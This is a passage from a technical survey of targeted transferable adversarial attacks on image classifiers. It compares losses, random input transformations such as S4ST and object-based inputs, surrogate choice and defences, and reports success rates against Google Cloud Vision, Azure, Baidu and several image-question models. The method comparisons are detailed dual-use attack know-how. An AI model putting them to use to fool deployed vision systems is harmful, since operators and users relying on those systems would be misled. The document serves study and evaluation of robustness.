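Wei and colleagues plotted the gradient's size during attacks from DenseNet-121 and concluded that self-universality keeps cross-entropy's gradient from vanishing. The plot cannot show that this is why transfer improves, because a sign attack discards the gradient's size. If restoring that size were the whole benefit, cross-entropy with self-universality should come much closer in transfer success than it does to the logit loss, whose gradient doesn't vanish either.

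The balance between the terms of the loss is a better explanation. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the target's logit has magnitude $1-p_t$, where $p_t$ is the target's probability. If that probability is 99% on the whole photograph and 50% on the enlarged region, the region gets 50 times as much weight. The updates then depend mostly on the region, which changes at every step, and this may be why the attack starts so slowly. With the logit loss, both pictures always get equal weight, and the early setback is much smaller.

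Later in the run, the target's probability approaches 1 on both pictures. At 99.9%, the size of the cross-entropy gradient with respect to the target logit has fallen to 0.001, the same as the weight on feature similarity. From about this point, the similarity term can strongly influence the direction of each step, and the attack keeps improving after plain cross-entropy would have levelled off. The exact point also depends on how strongly the pixels affect each term, which this comparison leaves out.

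The gradient of the logit loss with respect to the target logit has a constant magnitude of 1, so feature similarity never contributes more than a small share of the step. Wei and colleagues give a related reason for the smaller gain, which is that the logit loss can improve without limit while the cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, and this limits the effect of the similarity term. But they chose $\lambda = 0.001$ in tests with cross-entropy. A larger value might suit the logit loss better, so the method may be able to gain more than the 3.7 points reported on the easiest pair.

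### Making each block work alone

The self-universality attack requires the whole perturbation to work on different pictures, while *Everywhere Attack* requires separate parts of the perturbation to work by themselves. The attacker divides the altered image into 16 blocks and, at each step, places nine of them each on its own blank image. The attack then tries to get all nine images and the complete image classified as the target class.

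This is because different networks use different regions of an image to recognise the target. With cross-entropy and VGG-16 as the surrogate, the regions that the surrogate used covered on average only 38% of those that ResNet-50 used. Attacking the blocks raised this to 65%. The method requires a lot of computation, since it processes ten images per step, compared with two for the self-universality attack.

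The same paper independently tests self-universality. When perturbations were computed on ResNet-50 for 200 steps, average success on four other networks was 38.6% with the logit loss, 39.9% with logit calibration, 40.9% with suppression of strong rivals and 42.2% with self-universality. Attacking blocks raised success to 49.7% with the logit loss and 50.7% with self-universality. This reduced self-universality's lead over the logit loss from 3.6 points to 1.0, so attacking blocks and self-universality probably provide much of the same benefit.

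*Everywhere Attack* also repeats the grey-image experiment with 100 target classes, which allows a broader check of the link between universality and transfer. The first number in each table cell is the percentage of images on which the universal perturbation worked. The second is the average transfer success of the ordinary single-image attack, also as a percentage.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 |
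|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 8.1 / 21.1 | 8.0 / 8.7 | 19.2 / 0.2 | 1.9 / 1.5 |
| Cross-entropy + blocks | 19.4 / 36.8 | 28.3 / 30.5 | 61.5 / 10.2 | 4.8 / 6.0 |
| Logit loss | 20.7 / 38.6 | 17.5 / 24.2 | 64.9 / 7.7 | 3.6 / 2.1 |
| Logit loss + blocks | 25.1 / 49.7 | 27.3 / 38.5 | 70.5 / 15.2 | 5.0 / 8.4 |

On ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, the two measures rank the four attacks in the same order. On DenseNet-121 and VGG-16, the rankings differ only in the order of one neighbouring pair. This is better evidence than the original comparison of I-FGSM with TMDI, though four related attacks are still a small sample. The link again does not hold between surrogates, since VGG-16's perturbations work on the most images but transfer worse than those from ResNet-50 or DenseNet-121. An attacker could use universality to compare attacks on one surrogate, but not to choose the surrogate.

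## Do the losses or the random image transformations do most of the work?

Almost all the high success rates from single images came from attacks that also transformed the image at random before computing each gradient. The transformations might therefore explain some of the improvement credited to long runs and better losses. In most tests, neither a long run nor a better loss achieves much without a random transformation, but when the attack includes one, replacing cross-entropy with a better loss can more than double the success rate.

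### The three standard additions, one at a time

Zhao and colleagues ran targeted attacks with momentum, translation smoothing and diverse inputs, first separately and then together. Only diverse inputs produced substantial targeted transfer when used alone, and combining all three worked best. They note that the earlier attempts that found targeted transfer extremely difficult had used only momentum.

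Their explanation is that momentum can steady the attack's direction but cannot make it more accurate, and that diverse inputs may do better than translation smoothing because the transformation changes at every step. When Xie and colleagues introduced diverse inputs, they suggested that networks trained on the same photographs may have similarly structured class boundaries, so an image that still fools the surrogate after small random changes is more likely to fool another network.

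A failed experiment also suggests that the transformation has to vary. In *Improving the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples through Object-Based Diverse Input*, Byun, Cho and colleagues (2022) tried ATTA, an earlier method that trains a small network to transform the image in a way that weakens the attack, then looks for a perturbation that survives the transformation. ATTA did poorly in targeted attacks even after they retrained it with the logit loss, and they suspect this was because it reuses one fixed transformation.

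### Why random transformations need many steps

Suppose that, for one colour value, the gradient averages $m$ over all possible transformations and varies around that average with standard deviation $\sigma$. With a decay factor of 1, the running total after $n$ steps averages $nm$, while its random part has a standard deviation of only $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. If the draws are independent and roughly normal, the total has the same sign as $m$ with probability

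$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{n}\,\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Average gradient relative to its spread | 20 steps | 300 steps | 900 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67% | 96% | 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 59% | 81% | 93% |

After 20 steps, the attack is still moving many colour values the wrong way. A more varied transformation might halve the ratio, and the attack would then need four times as many steps for the same accuracy. In a real attack, $m$ also changes as the image changes, so the percentages are only illustrative. But they suggest why extra steps help most when the transformation is random, since a fixed transformation leaves no randomness to average out.

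### Without a transformation, every loss fails

Peng and colleagues combined several losses with several transformations in 300-step attacks towards ten target classes. Without a transformation, the success rate was near zero whichever loss they used. Only transformations improved it notably, and the researchers describe the differences between losses as minor.

Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark is a partial exception, since the logit loss averaged 11.2% there without a random transformation.

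Peng and colleagues also noticed a similarity between iterative attacks and trained generators. They retrained M3D, a successor to TTP, on different numbers of photographs. It had almost no success with too few and improved with more, much as an iterative attack improves with stronger transformations. This led them to propose the "self-universal hypothesis" that transforming one image can substitute for a large collection of images.

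According to the hypothesis, a photograph contains traces of many classes that a network normally overlooks. For example, enlarging a photograph of a vase made "vase" less dominant relative to other classes, while shrinking it made the network's confidence in each class more erratic. A perturbation that turns all these traces towards the target should therefore transfer better than one that only overcomes the main object.

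To test this, they took the 50 classes that ResNet-50 ranked highest on the original image at each of several sizes, and measured how far the attack pushed those classes down the ranking. Attacks with a wider range of scales pushed them further down and also transferred better. The same relationship held for five transformations that do not involve scaling. However, any targeted attack that survives resizing will push the original classes down at many sizes, so the correlation doesn't show that the overlooked classes are what makes an attack transfer.

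### The S4ST transformation

Peng and colleagues built a method called S4ST on this idea. At each step, the attacker first applies one random change to the whole image, such as a flip, a rotation or added noise. The attacker then divides the image into six blocks and, with a probability of 90%, rescales each one by a random factor between 1/1.9 and 1.9. The attacker fills the space around a shrunken block with zeros, and enlarges a block by cropping a random part of it and stretching that part to the block's full size. The image keeps its dimensions, so each step takes little more computation than one without S4ST.

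In 900-step attacks from ResNet-50 on 14 other networks, rescaling the whole image in this way averaged 59.9%. Adding the random changes raised this to 74.5%, and adding the blocks instead raised it to 75.0%. The full method reached 79.8%. The best earlier transformation in the comparison, which shuffles and rotates blocks of the image, reached 60.0%.

That lead of 19.8 points was partly due to the choice of methods for comparison. *S4ST* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same group, added two methods from 2023 to the comparison, T-Aug and H-Aug. Both apply random combinations of transformations that shift the regions on which the surrogate bases its decision. H-Aug reached 68.8%, which would have cut the original lead to 11 points. The later paper also improves S4ST, mainly by using flips and colour changes as the additional transformations, and the new version reached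 83.0%.

The table gives average success on the 14 networks. Every attack used margin-calibrated cross-entropy and 900 steps, so only the transformation differs.

| Transformation | Average success (%) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 1.24 |
| Diverse inputs | 22.4 | 1.44 |
| Resized diverse inputs | 27.3 | 1.24 |
| Object-based inputs | 58.1 | 5.11 |
| Block shuffling and rotation | 60.0 | 1.84 |
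| T-Aug | 65.5 | 1.33 |
| H-Aug | 68.8 | 5.64 |
| S4ST, later version | 83.0 | 1.45 |

Diverse inputs could have provided much of the gain with better settings. The usual settings enlarge the image by only about 10%. Changing them raised the average from 22.4% to 36.6%, and combining enlargement with shrinking over a wide range raised it to 56.8%. Researchers had copied both the mild settings and the short runs from non-targeted attacks.

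Liu and colleagues chose the new version's settings without using any victim model. They attacked the surrogate, ResNet-50, with different settings and kept the settings whose images still fooled it after rotation, scaling and ten other simple transformations. How well the images survived these transformations matched how well they transferred to other networks fairly closely, so an attacker could also tune a transformation using only the surrogate.

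### Why scaling works so well

The later paper gives a different explanation for the success of scaling, based on how networks arrange images by their features. For each of 1,000 images, Liu and colleagues found the 100 most similar images according to one network and checked how many were also on another network's list. For unaltered photographs, the lists from the surrogate, ResNet-50, shared 42% of their images with the victims' lists. After an attack without transformations, the victims' new lists still shared 32% with their old ones, but ResNet-50's shared only 10%. The attack had rearranged the surrogate's features much more than the victims'.

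They reason that a good transformation should bring the surrogate's features back towards their normal arrangement, which other networks partly share. Scaling did this best of the simple transformations they tried, and over the widest range of strengths. It also transferred best when used alone in a full attack, averaging 58.0%, compared with 48.8% for shearing and 48.4% for perspective changes.

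Scaling may have this advantage partly because most training programs crop and resize photographs at random, which teaches networks to recognise objects at many sizes. Liu and colleagues compared three ResNet-50s trained with the usual range of random cropping, half that range, or no cropping. Transformation-based attacks transferred less well from surrogates trained with less cropping, and victims trained with less cropping were harder to fool. The network trained without cropping was also less accurate, at 69.0% on ImageNet instead of 76.1%, which may have made it a worse surrogate. Scaling-based attacks were still the strongest from that network, so cropping during training does not fully explain their advantage.

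The same paper provides more evidence against treating gradient size as the key to transfer. Liu and colleagues kept the loss fixed and measured the average gradient size over 900 steps for each transformation. Across transformations, this average was only weakly related to success on the victim models.

### How much does the loss add?

In Zhao and colleagues' 300-step attacks, the logit loss performed substantially better than cross-entropy when both were combined with diverse inputs. Its success rate was 29.9 points higher from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121. Across all twelve surrogate-victim pairs, it averaged 22.7%, compared with 9.9% for cross-entropy.

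Byun and colleagues' attack lets us compare this gain with the gain from a stronger transformation. At each step, their object-based inputs method places the current image on a 3D model of a package, a pillow or a book, then renders the object from a random angle and distance, with random lighting and background. The renderer is differentiable, so the gradient passes back to the flat image. By default, the attack uses the logit loss and 300 steps. The table combines their results with those of Zhao and colleagues, in per cent.

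| Surrogate → victim | Cross-entropy, diverse inputs | Logit loss, diverse inputs | Logit loss, object-based inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 42.6 | 72.5 | 86.8 |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 30.4 | 62.7 | 76.8 |
| ResNet-50 → Inception-v3 | 4.1 | 9.4 | 67.4 |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 19.4 | 43.7 | 71.6 |
| VGG-16 → DenseNet-121 | 0.1 | 13.2 | 71.1 |

On the first two pairs, changing the loss added about twice as many points as changing the transformation afterwards. From DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, the two changes added similar amounts. The transformation accounted for most of the gain on the other two pairs, where the logit loss with diverse inputs had stayed below 14%. Byun and colleagues repeated the middle column's attacks and got results within 1.1 points on all five pairs, so differences between the two groups' code are unlikely to explain the pattern.

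The last row also changes the comparison with trained generators, because its 71.1% from VGG-16 to DenseNet-121 is well above the 45.8% that TTP reached from the similar VGG-19, although the target classes differed. VGG-16 is therefore a better surrogate than it appeared from the earlier attacks.

Averaged over four surrogates and nine victims, changing from diverse to object-based inputs tripled the success rate, from 12.6% to 37.6%. Byun and colleagues' headline figures are higher, at 47.0% compared with 28.3% for the best earlier combinations. They reached 47.0% by adding variance tuning, which uses gradients from nearby images to stabilize each step and raised the time per image from about 6 seconds to about a minute.

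More variation did not always help. In attacks from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4 using only the pillow, the success rate rose from 7.8% to 30.5% as they widened the range of camera angles from ±5° to ±35°, but fell to 26.0% at ±45°. They suggest that the attack had begun to overfit to the extreme views, but 300 steps may also have been too few for so much randomness. Liu and colleagues similarly found that S4ST failed to converge within 900 steps when it used more than six blocks.

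### Do losses matter less with stronger transformations?

The only combination missing from the comparison is cross-entropy with object-based inputs. Weng and colleagues came closest to testing it when they replaced the logit loss in Byun and colleagues' attack with two forms of calibrated cross-entropy. The table gives their average percentage success rates on the nine victim models after 300 steps.

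| Surrogate | Logit loss | T = 5 | Margin-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 53.4 | 55.5 | 57.2 |
| VGG-16 | 37.7 | 41.9 | 41.7 |
| DenseNet-121 | 42.6 | 45.0 | 45.6 |
| Inception-v3 | 16.9 | 17.7 | 16.3 |

These differences are small, but so were those between the same losses with diverse inputs. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the margin-based method's lead over the logit loss grew from 4.7 points with diverse inputs to 6.5 with object-based diverse inputs, while the lead of $T=5$ shrank from 6.0 to 2.1. These results give no sign that a stronger transformation makes the choice between these three losses irrelevant.

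But the transformation can change which loss is best. From VGG-16 to DenseNet-121 with diverse inputs, cross-entropy at $T=5$ reached 7.8%, against 13.9% for the logit loss. With object-based inputs, it reached 79.5%, against 71.1%. This is probably because VGG-16 is less confident in the target when the image appears on a tilted pillow or book, so cross-entropy at this temperature saturates later. If so, a strong transformation partly does what Weng and colleagues designed calibration to do, and the best temperature depends on the transformation as well as the surrogate.

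The gap between plain cross-entropy and the logit loss usually narrows. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) provides the best test because it adds the same block-based inputs to both losses in 200-step attacks. The table shows the logit loss's average lead over cross-entropy on four victim models, in percentage points, for the usual targets and the hardest to reach.

| Surrogate | Usual targets: without / with blocks | Hardest targets: without / with blocks |
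|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 17.5 / 12.9 | 14.5 / 5.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 15.5 / 8.0 | 9.3 / 4.5 |
| VGG-16 | 7.5 / 5.0 | 3.9 / 4.9 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.6 / 2.4 | 0.7 / 1.8 |

The blocks reduced the lead by between a quarter and two-thirds with ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 as surrogates. The lead grew slightly with Inception-v3, from which neither loss transferred well. The enlarged crops used in the self-universality attack similarly reduced the lead from 27.5 points to 21.3 for transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121. Both methods also process more than one image per step, so part of the benefit to cross-entropy could come from averaging more gradients.

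On the usual targets, cross-entropy with blocks outperformed the plain logit loss with three of the four surrogates. From DenseNet-121, for example, it averaged 30.5%, compared with 24.2% for the logit loss. In those three cases, an attacker who could change either the loss or the inputs, but not both, would have done better to change the inputs, although this took much more computation.

Clean feature mixup (2023) applies a similar idea inside the surrogate. It mixes in features from unaltered images, so the perturbation has to produce target-class features strong enough to survive the interference. In the 200-step tests in *Everywhere Attack*, clean feature mixup averaged 60.9% success with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, compared with 38.6% for the logit loss, and adding blocks raised clean feature mixup's average to 69.8%. In Liu and colleagues' test on ten target classes, clean feature mixup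 with resized diverse inputs averaged 71.5% across 15 ordinary and defended networks, compared with 77.7% for S4ST. Random changes to the surrogate's features can therefore help nearly as much as the strongest changes to the image.

The choice of loss mattered here too. Weng and colleagues' normalised calibration outperformed the logit loss by 4.2 points on ResNet-50 with clean feature mixup, and by 3.0 points without it.

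It is not yet known whether plain cross-entropy would catch up under the strongest transformations, because S4ST's high averages all come from margin-calibrated cross-entropy, which cannot saturate. Running S4ST for 900 steps with plain cross-entropy would show how much of its 83.0% depends on the loss.

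## Where does targeted transfer still fall short after long runs?

S4ST averaged 83.0% targeted success on ordinary victim networks, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and the usual assigned targets. Targeted attacks do much worse with some other surrogates, or when the target is a class to which the network assigns very low probability. They do worst against defended victims. Comparing the targeted and non-targeted rates on the same victim shows how much of a shortfall is specific to targeted attacks. An image classified as the target is also misclassified, so the targeted rate can't exceed the non-targeted rate on the same images.

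### Both rates on the same victims

Wang and colleagues tested many attacks in both non-targeted form (10 steps) and targeted form (300 steps), using the same photographs, surrogate (ResNet-50) and victim models. The strongest targeted attack on undefended networks was L2T ("Learn to Transform"), which searches for the best combination of image transformations at each step. The table gives its success rates in per cent, with the non-targeted rate of plain I-FGSM for comparison.

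| Victim | I-FGSM, non-targeted | L2T, non-targeted | L2T, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 36.5 | 95.1 | 80.5 |
| Inception-v3 | 17.7 | 90.7 | 79.4 |
| ViT | 7.5 | 63.2 | 41.5 |
| Swin | 15.7 | 86.4 | 84.3 |
| Visformer | 14.4 | 88.0 | 93.6 |
| HGD | 5.9 | 85.5 | 86.8 |
| Adversarially trained network | 39.7 | 48.6 | 0.2 |
| Randomised smoothing | 26.2 | 39.6 | 0.0 |
| NRP | 42.3 | 80.2 | 2.7 |
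| DiffPure | 8.7 | 42.1 | 2.9 |

ViT, Swin and Visformer are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. The last five rows are defences. HGD, NRP and DiffPure are meant to clean the image before classification, and randomised smoothing classifies noisy copies of the image and takes a vote. An adversarially trained network is trained on altered images.

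Across the benchmark's seven undefended victim models, L2T's average success rate is 85.5% for non-targeted attacks and 77.6% for targeted ones, a gap of only about 8 points. The real gap is probably somewhat wider, because 10 steps were too few for the non-targeted attack to reach its best rate. This shows on Visformer, where the targeted attack succeeds more often.

Most attacks have a far larger gap between non-targeted and targeted success. Block shuffling and rotation averages 84.5% non-targeted success on the same seven networks, almost as much as L2T, but only 27.0% targeted success. Two attacks that cause errors about equally often can therefore differ by 50 points in how often they produce the target class.

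Against four of the five defences, L2T's targeted rate is close to zero. The non-targeted rates against the adversarially trained network are harder to interpret. I-FGSM hardly transfers to ordinary networks but scores 39.7% on this one, probably because the network misclassifies many unaltered photographs. L2T's rate is only 9 points higher. On NRP and DiffPure, L2T's non-targeted rate is more than 30 points above I-FGSM's, so the attack clearly causes errors there, but almost never the chosen one.

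One attack in the benchmark, OPS, appears to be an exception, with a targeted success rate of 45.2% on the adversarially trained network. No other transformation-based attack exceeds 0.2% there, and OPS reaches only 19.7% on undefended VGG-16. The 45.2% may be a mistake, perhaps from counting any misclassification as a success. Wang and colleagues conclude that all these targeted attacks have limited effect on defences.

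### Weak surrogates and a hard victim

The logit loss transfers poorly from VGG-16 and Inception-v3, and Inception-v3 is also hard to attack from other models. The table compares Zhao and colleagues' 300-step results with 200-step results for two later attacks from *Everywhere Attack*.

| Surrogate → victim | Logit loss | Clean feature mixup | Clean feature mixup + blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 → ResNet-50 | 11.2 | 26.1 | 34.7 |
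| VGG-16 → Inception-v3 | 0.9 | 3.8 | 9.3 |
| Inception-v3 → ResNet-50 | 2.9 | 12.3 | 29.8 |
| Inception-v3 → VGG-16 | 3.7 | 13.4 | 25.6 |
| ResNet-50 → Inception-v3 | 9.4 | 41.4 | 55.3 |
| DenseNet-121 → Inception-v3 | 7.6 | 35.2 | 43.6 |

Zhao and colleagues conjecture that ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 make better surrogates because of the shortcuts between their layers. Results from non-targeted attacks give this some support. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, an attack that lets more of the gradient flow through ResNet-50's shortcuts raises the success rate on VGG-16 from 57.9% to 73.2%.

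But a surrogate without shortcuts can still work well. With the S4ST transformation and 900 steps, Liu and colleagues averaged 76.8% targeted success from VGG-16 to seven other convolutional networks, compared with 92.3% from ResNet-50. If the lack of shortcuts is a handicap, a better transformation compensates for most of it.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that Inception-v3 may be hard to transfer to because of its heavily engineered design, which includes mixed filter sizes and two auxiliary classifiers (extra outputs that help during training), but they leave the question to future work. The filters alone probably don't explain it, because Inception-v4 has them too and is easier to fool. In Liu and colleagues' 900-step attacks with diverse inputs, Inception-v4 gave the target label for 35.4% of images and Inception-v3 for 15.4%. With S4ST the rates rose to 93.0% and 85.9%, so whatever protects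 Inception-v3 is much less effective against that attack.

Inception-v3 also resists non-targeted attacks, though less. With diverse inputs and 10 steps, Wang and colleagues' non-targeted attack fooled Inception-v3 57.1% of the time and VGG-16 71.0% of the time. Targeted attacks with the logit loss succeeded 9.4% of the time on Inception-v3 and 62.7% of the time on VGG-16. The two experiments used different image and step sizes, but the gap between the models is much larger for the targeted attack.

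Changing the surrogate can also help. In *Everywhere Attack*, replacing the ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained on adversarial examples with a very small perturbation budget raised the logit loss's success rate from 9.1% to 26.1% on Inception-v3 and from 13.4% to 23.2% on Swin. However, success on VGG-16 fell from 61.9% to 55.9%.

Even the stronger attacks transfer poorly from Inception-v3. Clean feature mixup with blocks averages 26.8% success with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, compared with 69.8% with ResNet-50. A poor surrogate matters less in practice than a hard victim model, because attackers choose the surrogate.

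### Targets that the network considers unlikely

Making a classifier predict a specific wrong class is harder than making it predict any wrong class, and how much harder depends on the target. Zhao and colleagues tested targets of different ranks and treated targeting the second-ranked class as practically equivalent to a non-targeted attack, since that class is the easiest wrong answer to reach. Weng and colleagues repeated the experiment with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the victim. The table gives success rates in per cent.

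| Loss | 2nd | 10th | 200th | 500th | 800th | 1,000th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, Zhao and colleagues | 89.9 | 76.7 | 49.7 | 43.1 | 37.0 | 25.1 |
| Cross-entropy, Weng and colleagues | 77.4 | 58.6 | 26.9 | 23.7 | 16.7 | 7.0 |
| Logit loss, Zhao and colleagues | 83.8 | 81.3 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 65.1 | 52.8 |
| Logit loss, Weng and colleagues | 83.7 | 83.2 | 74.5 | 71.5 | 64.9 | 52.4 |
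| Cross-entropy, T = 10 | 89.0 | 87.8 | 81.0 | 79.2 | 73.5 | 62.5 |
| Margin-based | 87.4 | 81.7 | 61.3 | 51.6 | 43.1 | 23.0 |
| Angle-based | 92.4 | 89.1 | 80.3 | 79.2 | 76.1 | 66.3 |

Targeted attacks still succeed less often when the target class is unlikely, though the better losses narrow the gap. From the easiest to the hardest targets, the success rate falls by 65 to 70 points with cross-entropy, 31 with the logit loss, and 26 with the angle-based loss, which does best on the last-ranked class.

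The two groups' cross-entropy results disagree at every rank. For the least likely class on the same pair of networks, *Everywhere Attack* reports 25.8% for cross-entropy and 51.6% for the logit loss after 200 steps. Both figures are close to Zhao and colleagues' results, so Weng and colleagues' 7.0% for cross-entropy is probably the outlier. Zhao and colleagues warn that testing only the easiest target would make cross-entropy look like the best loss, but in Weng and colleagues' run it was the worst loss even for that target.

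Margin-based calibration ends at 23.0%, less than half the logit loss's rate. This may be because the gap between the top two classes sets the scale, and neither class is the target during the many iterations a low-ranked target takes to rise. A small gap then acts like a low temperature and concentrates the downward push on a few classes. *Everywhere Attack* lists 52.3% for an attack it calls "Margin", but describes that attack as using a temperature, so it may have tested a different calibration.

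Success rates fall on unlikely targets, but less for the strongest attacks. From ResNet-50 to four victim models, the logit loss's average success rate falls from 38.6% on the usual targets to 25.8% on the least likely ones, a relative drop of a third. For clean feature mixup with blocks, the average falls from 69.8% to 59.1%, a relative drop of about 15%.

### Vision transformers

Targeted attacks at first transferred poorly between convolutional networks and transformers, which process images very differently. From ResNet-50 to Swin, the logit loss reached a targeted success rate of 13.4% after 200 steps. Clean feature mixup with blocks raised this to 54.2%, and S4ST, with 900 steps, raised it to 86.3%. L2T reached 84.3% on Swin, only two points below its non-targeted rate.

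Targeted attacks still transfer less well between convolutional networks and transformers than within either kind. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Liu and colleagues' S4ST averages 92.3% success on seven convolutional networks and 73.8% on seven transformers, with the lowest rates on ViT (63.0%) and DeiT (63.2%). Computing the images on four convolutional networks together raised the averages to 98.6% and 92.5%. Transfer from transformers to convolutional networks is weaker. Images computed on ViT succeed in 50.3% of attempts against convolutional networks, compared with 81.6% against other transformers.

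ViT is also hard to attack without a target (L2T's non-targeted success rate is 63.2%), so part of its resistance is not specific to targeted attacks.

### Victims trained to resist attacks

Adversarial training has prevented targeted transfer much more effectively than a change of architecture has. Weng and colleagues tested object-based inputs on two adversarially trained Inception-family networks. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, 300 steps and the logit loss, the attack had success rates of 0.7% and 1.7%, compared with 67.4% on the ordinary Inception-v3. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, it never succeeded on either network, and the calibrated losses did no better.

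Liu and colleagues report targeted and non-targeted success rates for the same targeted images after 900 steps. They count non-targeted successes only among photographs that the victim originally classified correctly, so the attack gets no credit for errors the victim would have made anyway. In each cell of the table, the first number is the targeted rate and the second is the rate of any error, both in per cent. The budgets are those used to train the victims, and the $\ell_\infty$ budget is presumably on the same scale as the attack's 16. Ensemble adversarial training uses attacks computed on other networks.

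| Victim's training | No transformation | Object-based inputs | S4ST | S4ST, four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ budget 0.1 | 0.2 / 42.4 | 65.6 / 88.8 | 89.2 / 96.7 | 96.6 / 99.0 |
| $\ell_2$ budget 0.5 | 0.0 / 28.6 | 3.5 / 44.5 | 13.7 / 54.5 | 27.2 / 64.4 |
| $\ell_\infty$ budget 1 | 0.0 / 19.1 | 0.6 / 28.2 | 2.2 / 31.0 | 4.5 / 36.3 |
| Ensemble, Inception-v3 | 0.0 / 17.8 | 14.4 / 51.4 | 42.3 / 71.0 | 70.8 / 87.1 |
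| Ensemble, Inception-ResNet-v2 | 0.0 / 12.4 | 3.2 / 27.6 | 12.4 / 40.1 | 30.5 / 56.9 |

The gap between the rate of causing any error and the rate of producing the chosen class has narrowed considerably on victims with ensemble adversarial training. On Inception-v3, it is 16 points when S4ST is used with four surrogates. Networks trained on adversarial examples made against themselves are more robust, and a modest increase in the perturbation budget used in training makes them much more so. Against the network trained with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 1, the strongest attack here still causes an error on more than a third of images but produces the chosen class on fewer than one in twenty.

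These attacks ran three times as long as Zhao and colleagues' and used a loss designed not to saturate, so stopping early is unlikely to explain the remaining gap. If targeted transfer depends on recognisable features of the target class, as Zhao and colleagues concluded, some of the gap exists because building such a feature within a small perturbation budget is harder than disrupting one.

Changing the surrogate can still make a large difference. The distribution relevant attack (DRA) fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients follow the distribution of real images in each class. On ten target classes, Liu and colleagues measured DRA's success at 73.4% against the network with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 and 71.8% against one with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5, compared with 18.1% and 28.3% for S4ST.

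The tradeoff is that DRA does worse on ordinary victims, with 55.9% on Swin compared with 88.0% for S4ST. It also needs 1.2 million training images. But its results show that a victim can resist nearly every attack from an ordinary surrogate and still be open to targeted transfer. They also fit the view that recognisable features matter, since fine-tuning pushes the surrogate's gradients towards what real members of a class look like.

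### Commercial services

In Zhao and colleagues' test on Google Cloud Vision, the logit loss produced the target label for 18 of 100 images and removed the true label for 51. The service had labelled all the original photographs correctly.

The scoring was lenient towards targeted attacks. The service lists up to ten labels with a confidence of at least 50%, and a targeted attack succeeded if the target or a label with a similar meaning appeared anywhere on the list. A non-targeted attack succeeded only if the true label did not appear at all. Judging only the top label would probably have widened the gap between the targeted and non-targeted success rates. The 18% was measured on 100 images, so its standard error is nearly 4 points.

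Later tests reached much higher targeted rates. The table gives them in per cent, according to whether the attack used one surrogate or several.

| Test on Google Cloud Vision | One surrogate | Several surrogates | Non-targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, logit loss | – | 18 | 51 |
| Weng and colleagues, logit loss | – | 16 | 51 |
| *Everywhere Attack*, clean feature mixup + blocks | 47 | – | – |
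| Peng and colleagues, first version of S4ST | 57 | 70 | – |
| Liu and colleagues, later version of S4ST | 55 | 86 | – |

The 47% figure is based on 100 images computed on the slightly robust ResNet-50. The plain logit loss reached only 6% with the same surrogate, so most of the improvement came from the attack.

The two S4ST tests are harder to compare with the others because they used five chosen target classes and broad lists of acceptable labels. Peng and colleagues accepted "dog" for a bulldog. ImageNet contains more than 100 dog breeds, so some unaltered photographs would probably have counted as successes. Liu and colleagues replaced the bulldog target but accepted "sign" for a street sign and "snout" for a hippopotamus. They checked unaltered images on Baidu's service, and none received a target label.

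Liu and colleagues also attacked Microsoft's Azure service and Baidu's. With one surrogate, they succeeded 66.8% of the time on Azure and 87% on Baidu. With several surrogates, the rates were 93% and 96%. Targeted transfer to commercial services has clearly improved since 2021, even allowing for the easier scoring. It is less clear whether the gap to non-targeted attacks has closed, because these later tests include no non-targeted rates. Readers can't infer those from the targeted rates either, since a service that returns a list may name both the target and the original object.

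Models that answer questions about images are also vulnerable to targeted transfer. Liu and colleagues had four of them choose the best description of each image from six options, including the true class and the target. On average, the models chose the target 58.2% of the time when the images were made with a single ResNet-50, and 83.8% when they were made with several surrogates. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a commercial model from 2024, was the most resistant, with rates of 37.8% for the single surrogate and 69.8% for several. Jia and colleagues' 2026 result on six commercial models was 85.5%, close to the 83.8% average.
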